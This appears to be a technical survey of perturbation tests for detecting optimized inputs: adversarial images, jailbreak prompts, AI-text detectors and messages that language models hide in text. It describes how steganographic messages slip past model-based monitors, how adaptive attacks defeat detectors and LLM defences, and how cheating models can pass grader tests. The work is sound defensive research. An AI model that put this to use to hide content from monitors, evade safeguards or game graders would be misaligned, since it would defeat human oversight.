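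Redundancy reduces the length of the message a text can hide. If each binary choice can be recovered with only 60% accuracy, even the best code can carry at most about 0.029 bits per choice, or 29 bits in a text with 1,000 suitable choices. A paraphrase can therefore leave too little capacity for a long hidden argument but enough for a yes or no. If the paraphrase makes every choice completely random, no amount of repetition can preserve the message.

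Ordinary language is also redundant, which affects how testers should interpret current measurements. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini to hide short messages in answers to everyday requests, and collected 7,200 texts. The results show what the models can do when instructed, but not whether they hide messages unprompted. A fixed program checked whether each text contained its message, separately from whether a model could read it.

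The two checks often disagreed. In 168 texts the program found the message but the model didn't. In 706 texts the message could be recovered from patterns that the instructions hadn't specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of these. Models also differed in how well they could read such texts. On one set of 158 texts, mostly by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. A monitor built on either of the other two models would have missed most of the messages that Gemini recovered.

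Tailor and colleagues then edited some texts to change a single letter of the hidden message. Gemini still returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and returned the edited one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was evidently reading the hidden content, but it may have corrected the changed letter to get a plausible word. A small change that damages only part of a hidden message can therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged.

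## False alarms from natural inputs

A perturbation test can wrongly flag photos, prompts and texts that nobody optimized, because many of them are fragile under small changes. It can also miss an optimized item that tolerates such changes, such as a message hidden in a redundant code.

### Photos that a classifier finds hard

Suppose a network only just labels a photo of a fox-like cat as a cat. If the photo's distance from a flat decision boundary is 0.1 times the standard deviation of the noise, 46% of its noisy copies change label. A picture that an attacker has pushed the same distance past the boundary gives the same result, so counting label changes can't distinguish it from the natural photo.

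Detectors for adversarial images also flag natural photos that the network gets wrong. For *AdvCheck*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) collected 500 CIFAR-10 pictures that a network misclassified without any attack. Existing detectors flagged about 70% of such pictures on average, and the paper's own detector flagged up to 97%. That detector measures how strongly the network's confidence in its chosen label depends on activity in one internal layer. The dependence was up to a thousand times stronger for adversarial pictures than for correctly classified ones. It was similarly strong for pictures that the network got wrong after the researchers added random noise.

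Chen and colleagues count these flags as successes, which is reasonable if the detector is meant to catch wrong labels, but they are false alarms if it is meant to catch attacks. The network misclassifies about 9% of unfamiliar CIFAR-10 pictures, so an attack detector that flagged 97% of the misclassified pictures and nothing else would wrongly flag 8.7% of all natural pictures. In the main comparison, the detector flagged none of the benign pictures for this network, apparently because that control group contained only pictures the network had labeled correctly.

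### Prompts that depend on their format

A model's answers to ordinary prompts can change with details that seem irrelevant. In 2023, Sclar and co-authors tested models on the same questions in different layouts. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points across layouts. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median difference was 6.4.

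In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with a question mark. The average was 69%, so most characters lowered the score far less than the question mark did.

Newer models are less fragile, but small changes still lower their scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied several kinds of typing and spacing errors to six sets of questions. The most harmful kind for each set lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt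 LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% without extended reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it.

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with 12 versions of the instructions. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the possible answers. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5 when another language model judged the written answers instead. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found that differences in accuracy across 140,000 responses depended largely on whether a program could extract the answer. A perturbation test with a rigid score can therefore register a change in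 layout as a change in content.

Better scoring doesn't remove the problem for individual prompts. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of them the verdict flipped at least once across the 12 versions. Flips in opposite directions cancel in an average, but a perturbation test judges one item at a time. These experiments measured correct answers rather than refusals, so they don't give a false positive rate for a jailbreak detector, but they are a reason to measure that rate separately for each model and score.

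### Things that have to be exact

Some natural inputs are supposed to stop working when one character changes. A login system rejects a password with a single wrong letter. A missing bracket can stop a program from running, and replacing "<" with "≤" can invalidate a proof. If a perturbation changes each character with a probability of 10%, a 40-character access key survives intact only 1.5% of the time. A language model also assigns the key a low probability, so a perplexity filter may flag it.

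DetectGPT can make a similar mistake with quotations, because a famous line that the model has memorized loses a lot of log-probability when reworded.

Exact details matter inside ordinary prompts too. Swapping neighboring characters in 10% of the words lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on math problems from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding filler words such as "um" barely affected it. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the math failures to damaged numbers, which can't be recovered from the rest of the prompt. A reader can repair "porblem", but a swap that turns 48 into 84 creates a different problem, so a model that then gives a different answer may be working correctly.

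It isn't always clear whether an item that must be exact, such as a program, counts as natural. A programmer who edits code until it passes its tests has searched for passing code, so if small changes make the code fail those tests, that fragility is a correct sign of selection. But it isn't evidence of anything improper, since honest programming works this way.

### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

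A false alarm from a text detector can lead to an accusation of cheating. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study by Liang and co-authors, which also forms a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The study ran seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and they wrongly classified more than half as AI-generated. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

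The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had especially low perplexity, which suggests that the detectors penalized simple, predictable wording. An experiment supports this explanation, as false alarms fell when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of the eighth graders' essays.

Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, disputes how far this applies to its product. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) cites Turnitin's figure of less than 1% false positives for whole documents. Even a 1% rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of 100,000 honest essays.

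In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native speakers had submitted to an editing service between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the documents.

The extreme rates are partly due to the method. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. A detector that flags 100% of human texts at that threshold might still give AI texts higher scores, but the study included no AI texts to check this. It also had no comparison group of native speakers, so we can't tell from it how much of the error is due to the writers' background.

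The study gives stronger evidence on editing, because it compares each document with a version corrected by a professional editor. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate by 5 to 6 percentage points. It lowered the false positive rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, by 9 to 13 points, depending on which table in the paper is used. Both versions had the same author and content, so the detectors were reacting to style.

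The evidence on autistic writers is weaker. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Some posts were also written after ChatGPT's release, so a few of the flags may be correct.

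### When optimized items are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a test catches 99% of optimized items and wrongly flags 1% of natural ones, and one item in 1,000 is optimized. Among 100,000 items:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 100 | 99 |
| Natural | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, about 9%, are correct. Catching the one optimized item that was missed would hardly change that figure. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

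A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would keep about 98 optimized items and 10 natural ones from the 1,098 flagged, so 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if the same difficult photos or exact strings set off both tests, the second test removes none of the 999 false alarms.

For the same reason, drawing more noisy copies prevents only some false alarms. Suppose a test flags a photo if at least 30% of its copies change label. A photo with a true rate of 20% has about a 20% chance of reaching the threshold by luck when the test draws 20 copies. With 200 copies, the chance falls to about 0.05%. The cat that looks like a fox has a true rate of 46%. More copies raise its chance of a false alarm from 95% to almost 100%, because the photo really is fragile and the test measures this more precisely.

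### Thresholds that fail on new data

A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of one population may flag far more of another. Suppose the *T* values of natural items are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the items in a new collection score one unit higher on average, the same threshold flags 9%. If the optimized items also score one unit higher, the AUROC stays the same and doesn't reveal the increase in false alarms.

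Baidya and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a classifier that doesn't use perturbations. They trained the language model DeBERTa-v3 to classify human and AI answers from one collection and tested it on another. Its AUROC was still 0.876, but its accuracy was only 57.3%. The average score was above 0.99 for AI answers and 0.85 for human ones, with a threshold of 0.5. If it caught nearly all the AI answers, as these scores suggest, it must have wrongly flagged about 85% of the human ones.

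An overall false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If one writer in ten is a non-native speaker, a test that wrongly flags 0.5% of native speakers and 5.5% of non-native speakers has an overall false positive rate of 1%.

### Designing a fair evaluation

A fair evaluation needs natural controls that resemble the optimized items in every respect except the optimization. For images, the controls should include photos that the network misclassifies or barely gets right. For prompts, they should include code, access keys and misspelled questions. For detectors of AI text, they should be human texts of the same length, genre and level of polish as the AI texts. Baidya and colleagues controlled for length by pairing each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count. Without this step, a classifier could have done well just by flagging longer answers.

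The results should include the share of optimized items that the test catches at a false positive rate of 1% or 0.1%, because a summary score can look good even when the false positive rate is unacceptable. Pudasaini and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs. It reached an F1 score of about 0.80 on one benchmark, although it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. F1 doesn't count the human texts that a classifier correctly accepts. The flagged human texts had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for the accepted ones, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize formatting.

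An evaluator needs a large control group to show that the false positive rate is low. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, the evaluator has to test about 3,000 natural items with no false alarms. The evaluator should set the threshold on one natural population and then apply it unchanged to others.

Testing several families of changes shows whether a finding depends on just one of them. Each family also needs a check that its changes don't alter the correct result. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge samples of their altered questions and had people check the riskiest changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question still contained everything needed to answer it.

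Finally, the test should be evaluated on some optimizers that weren't used to build it. Holding back a few images or texts from an optimizer that was used isn't enough, because they resemble the others it produced. The same applies to detecting generated text. One of Pudasaini and colleagues' classifiers missed 0.4% of texts by Gemini 3 Pro but 23% of those by GPT-5.2, and its training data included neither model's texts. Another classifier, trained on different data, missed 18% of the Gemini texts and 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts. An evaluation with only one of these generators could have ranked either classifier first, depending on the generator.

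## What it costs an attacker to be robust

Even an evaluation that includes unfamiliar optimizers can overstate how well a test works if nobody designed those optimizers to pass it. An attacker who knows about the test can optimize partly for the average score of an item's altered copies, so that the search favors items that keep their effect when altered. Nothing about optimization rules out such items, but they require larger changes to the input, more computation and more work from the attacker.

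### Optimizing the average

The general method is called *expectation over transformation*, "expectation" being the statistician's word for an average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. An ordinary attack looks for an image *x* with a high log-probability for the wrong label *y*. Their method takes a whole distribution of random changes *t*, such as rotations, shifts and noise, and looks for an image with a high average:

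E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*))]

A perturbation test subtracts the score of the perturbed copies from the original's score to get the drop *T*. If the attacker's search raises the copies' score enough, *T* becomes small.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photos this way, each toward a randomly chosen wrong label. Under random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise, the network gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct one 0.9% of the time.

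For physical objects, the random changes include rendering the object from a new angle, at a new distance and in new light, while the search adjusts only the colors on its surface. In 100 photos of the 3D-printed turtle, the network labeled it a rifle in 82, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2, a slightly weaker result than the "every viewpoint" of the first announcement. It labeled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 photos, as another wrong object in 31 and correctly in 10. It always labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

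Athalye and colleagues also found that withstanding a wider range of changes generally requires a larger alteration. An image that has to withstand only rotations of up to 30° needs less alteration than one that also has to withstand shifts and rescaling. In simulations, the 3D objects needed about a hundred times as much color change per pixel as the flat pictures, and they were given the attacker's label less often (83.4% of the time). The color comparison is rough because one measurement is of a surface pattern and the other is of a picture.

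### What the extra change amounted to

Carlini and Wagner measured what it takes to evade a test that perturbs the network instead of the image. The test uses *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network, and flags an image if the output varies too much between runs. It caught 75% of altered MNIST digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures when the attack was not designed to evade it.

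The attackers then searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. They measured the change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. For digits, this distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it grew about fivefold, but the changes remained invisible.

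A defence that blurs every image was much easier to beat. An attack that ignored the blur had to change digits three times as much to still work after blurring. When Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer of the network, the average distance didn't increase. A fixed blur gives the attacker only one slightly different network to fool, rather than the large family that dropout creates.

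### A minimum distance

For Gaussian noise, a theorem sets a minimum price that holds for any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a classifier that labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose noisy copies of a cat photo get the label "cat" with probability at least *p*, and noisy copies of the altered photo get "desktop computer" with probability at least *p*. Their results imply a minimum distance between the two photos:

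1. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that a noisy copy of *x* gets the label "cat". It is at least *p* at the original and at most 1 − *p* at the altered photo.
2. Convert *h* into a number of standard deviations, *z* = Φ⁻¹(*h*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Then *z* is at least Φ⁻¹(*p*) at the original and at most −Φ⁻¹(*p*) at the altered photo.
3. Whatever the network, *z* can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A flat boundary at right angles to the alteration is the worst case, and there *z* changes at exactly this rate.
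4. Since *z* has to fall by at least 2Φ⁻¹(*p*), the photos are at least 2σΦ⁻¹(*p*) apart.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the minimum change is 2 × 0.25 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The table compares three noise levels. The third column shows the minimum change spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color picture. The last column gives the accuracy Cohen and colleagues measured on natural ImageNet photos, using networks they had trained on noisy photos.

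| Noise σ | Minimum distance for *p* = 0.99 | Change per pixel value (scale of 0 to 255) | Accuracy on natural photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 1.5 | 57% |
| 1.0 | 4.65 | 3.1 | 44% |

Stronger noise forces the attacker to alter the image more, but it also hides what is in the picture. At σ = 1.0, the noise's standard deviation equals the full range from black to white. The network then mislabels more than half of all natural photos, yet the attacker still only has to change each pixel value by about 3 steps, while standard attacks on CIFAR-10 are allowed to change it by up to 8.

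A strict enough test does guarantee detection of attacks below the minimum distance. Suppose it uses noise with σ = 0.25 and rejects every image unless at least 97.7% of the noisy copies share a label. An attacker who starts from a correctly labeled photo that passes the test must then move it a distance of more than 1.0 to get a wrong label accepted. But only 49% of the ImageNet photos in Cohen and colleagues' experiment got the correct label that consistently, so the test would reject or mislabel the rest. Lowering the threshold to 70% would accept more photos but reduce the minimum distance to 0.26.

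The theorem only sets a minimum distance. The tester can't measure how far an image has moved without the original, and an image that has moved far enough can be as stable as any natural photo. Checking stability this precisely is also slow, because it takes many noisy copies. An image that keeps its label in only 90% of noisy copies still has a 12% chance of keeping it in all 20 copies of a 20-copy test. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to estimate the probabilities, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photo.

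### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

If a photo keeps its label in 97.7% of its noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier is guaranteed to return that label after any change up to a distance of 0.5. That is half the distance covered by the strict test's guarantee. Tramèr's theorem also halves the distance, turning a detector that handles any change up to *ε* into a classifier that handles any change up to *ε*/2.

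Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is correct for every change up to *ε*/2 can detect changes up to *ε* if it rejects any image that has a differently labeled image within *ε*/2. Suppose an altered photo up to *ε* from the original passed with the wrong label. The point halfway between them is within *ε*/2 of both, so it would need the wrong label to match the altered photo and the correct label to match the original. It can't have both, so no such photo can pass. The detector also rejects natural photos that lie near a boundary.

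Both constructions depend on a search that is too slow to be practical, so there may be a fast detector that no fast classifier can match. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results, because a shortage of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does.

To check a published detector, Tramèr starts from 100% and subtracts the detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, this left at least 75% for changes up to a distance of 2.9. If that claim were true, it would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The best classifier known at the time reached 30% there. Another detector supposedly withstood changes of up to 8.9 on MNIST. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could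 often submit that other image, which the detector should accept.

A detector can pass the check and still fail. The noise test by Roth and colleagues is one of the two that passed, because its results implied a classifier with 66% accuracy, below the 79% that researchers had already achieved. Informed attackers still evaded the test completely.

The check is useful for newer claims too. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combines a detector with classifiers trained on adversarial images, and counts an attack as a failure if the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly. Against the paper's own adaptive attack, adding the detector raised the share of attacks that failed from 55.88% to 83.08% for one classifier and from 6.84% to 77.44% for a much weaker one. To apply the check, one would subtract false alarms from these figures and compare the results with those of the best classifiers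 at half the permitted change. The large gain for the weak classifier gives outsiders good reason to try stronger attacks.

### The false alarms behind a guarantee

Some detectors come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can evade them. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for a network whose outputs provably can't change faster than its input. An attack must use part of its permitted distance to reach the boundary of the wrong label's region, so it can't get far inside. With a permitted distance of *ε*, the wrong label's lead over the next one is at most √2 · *ε*, and the detector flags every image with a lead smaller than that.

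On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful attack within the limit, as the proof guarantees. But many natural pictures also have small leads, so it flagged 10.5% of them at a limit of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. A limit of 0.5 corresponds to a change of about 2 steps in each pixel value, so guaranteed protection against a change this faint means rejecting more than half of natural pictures.

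Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule based on randomized smoothing. At a limit of 1.0, it flagged every natural ImageNet photo, which was inevitable with their settings of σ = 0.25 and 512 noisy copies. That limit is four standard deviations, and according to Cohen and colleagues, a guarantee at that distance takes about 100,000 copies, even for an image whose label never changes.

For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the proven limit on the network's outputs with an estimate, so the guarantee covers only some of the attacks. At a limit of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of natural CIFAR-10 pictures. With a network trained on adversarial images, this fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. The network that classified more robustly thus gave better detection, as one would expect from Tramèr's theorem.

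### Making the search more expensive

An attacker writing to a language model doesn't have to stay within a small distance of an original text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A test for fragility can still increase the computation such attacks need. If a search scores every candidate on 20 randomly altered copies, it needs 20 times as many model runs. GCG's standard search would go from 256,000 runs to 5.12 million, and from 90 minutes to about 30 hours.

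That may be enough to stop a casual attacker, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against some unsophisticated attacks. But they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. The attacker runs the search once and may use the result many times, whereas a defence like SmoothLLM runs extra copies of every prompt. With ten copies each, a million prompts a day require ten million model runs, about twice as many as the attacker's entire search.

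Adapting an attack also takes skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences against adversarial examples that they examined, but no single strategy worked on all of them. They concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The attacks on language models used more general search methods, so adapting an attack probably takes less skilled work now than it did then.

### Keeping the changes secret

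An attacker can't average over changes they don't know about. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) applies Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but doesn't have a secret key. The paper's defence isn't meant for attackers with full access to the system, who would also have the key.

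A perturbation test could use such a key to select its family of changes. Keeping the key secret helps little if different families have similar effects. The kinds of noise and compression that Dziedzic and Krishnan compared often did. An attacker may also be able to build a good substitute for the hidden parts. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the MNIST network on separate data and tuned images against that copy. In 90% of cases, the images also fooled the network with dropout, which Carlini and Wagner hadn't used in the search. Increasing the average change to the images by another 15% raised this to 98%.

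New random noise for every input isn't a secret in this sense, because the attacker can average over the noise without knowing the draw. Switching between different families of changes is harder to prepare for, but it fails if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a test picks one of ten families at random each time, and an altered image survives six of them. The image passes 60% of the time, and at least one of three attempts passes about 94% of the time. The test is more useful if a failed attempt has consequences, such as the loss of an account.

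### Optimizers that ignore the test

Much optimization involves no attacker. If a language model learns to exploit a flaw in its grader, training favors answers that still score well after renaming or rewording only if the reward depends on their doing so. A test based on such changes can therefore stay informative for a long time if it isn't part of the reward. It can still miss hacks that happen to survive the changes, as the PGD pictures survived flips and crops that the network had learned to ignore.

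The test can also influence the result without being part of the reward. Suppose it catches 90% of models that have learned to cheat, and a developer discards every model that fails and trains another. If all the models cheat, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 passes. The developer has then selected a cheating model because it passed the test.

### Testing after the search has ended

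A tester has an advantage if the attacker must commit to an item before the tester chooses the changes. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that computing after the input arrives can make a defence stronger in principle. They built a task where every correct answer moves a long calculation forward by some number of steps. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until the model fails, then use encryption to hide how far the calculation has gone. A defender who can compute after receiving the question continues the calculation. Under several cryptographic assumptions, this defender withstands attackers who can defeat any fixed model with the same training budget and a limit on how much computation it can use to answer.

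The task is artificial, and the defence doesn't use perturbations. Experiments on real image defences have been less encouraging. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra computation on each input. None of them withstood adaptive attacks better than fixed defences did, and all took more computation to run.

Perturbation testers have the greatest advantage with stored material, such as old prompts in a log or answers already submitted to a benchmark, because they can apply a kind of change that nobody had thought of when the attacker ran the search. An item may still survive because its effect doesn't depend on fine details; PAIR's jailbreaks, for example, survive typing errors. If the attacker learns the result and can submit a new version, the attacker can also continue the search.
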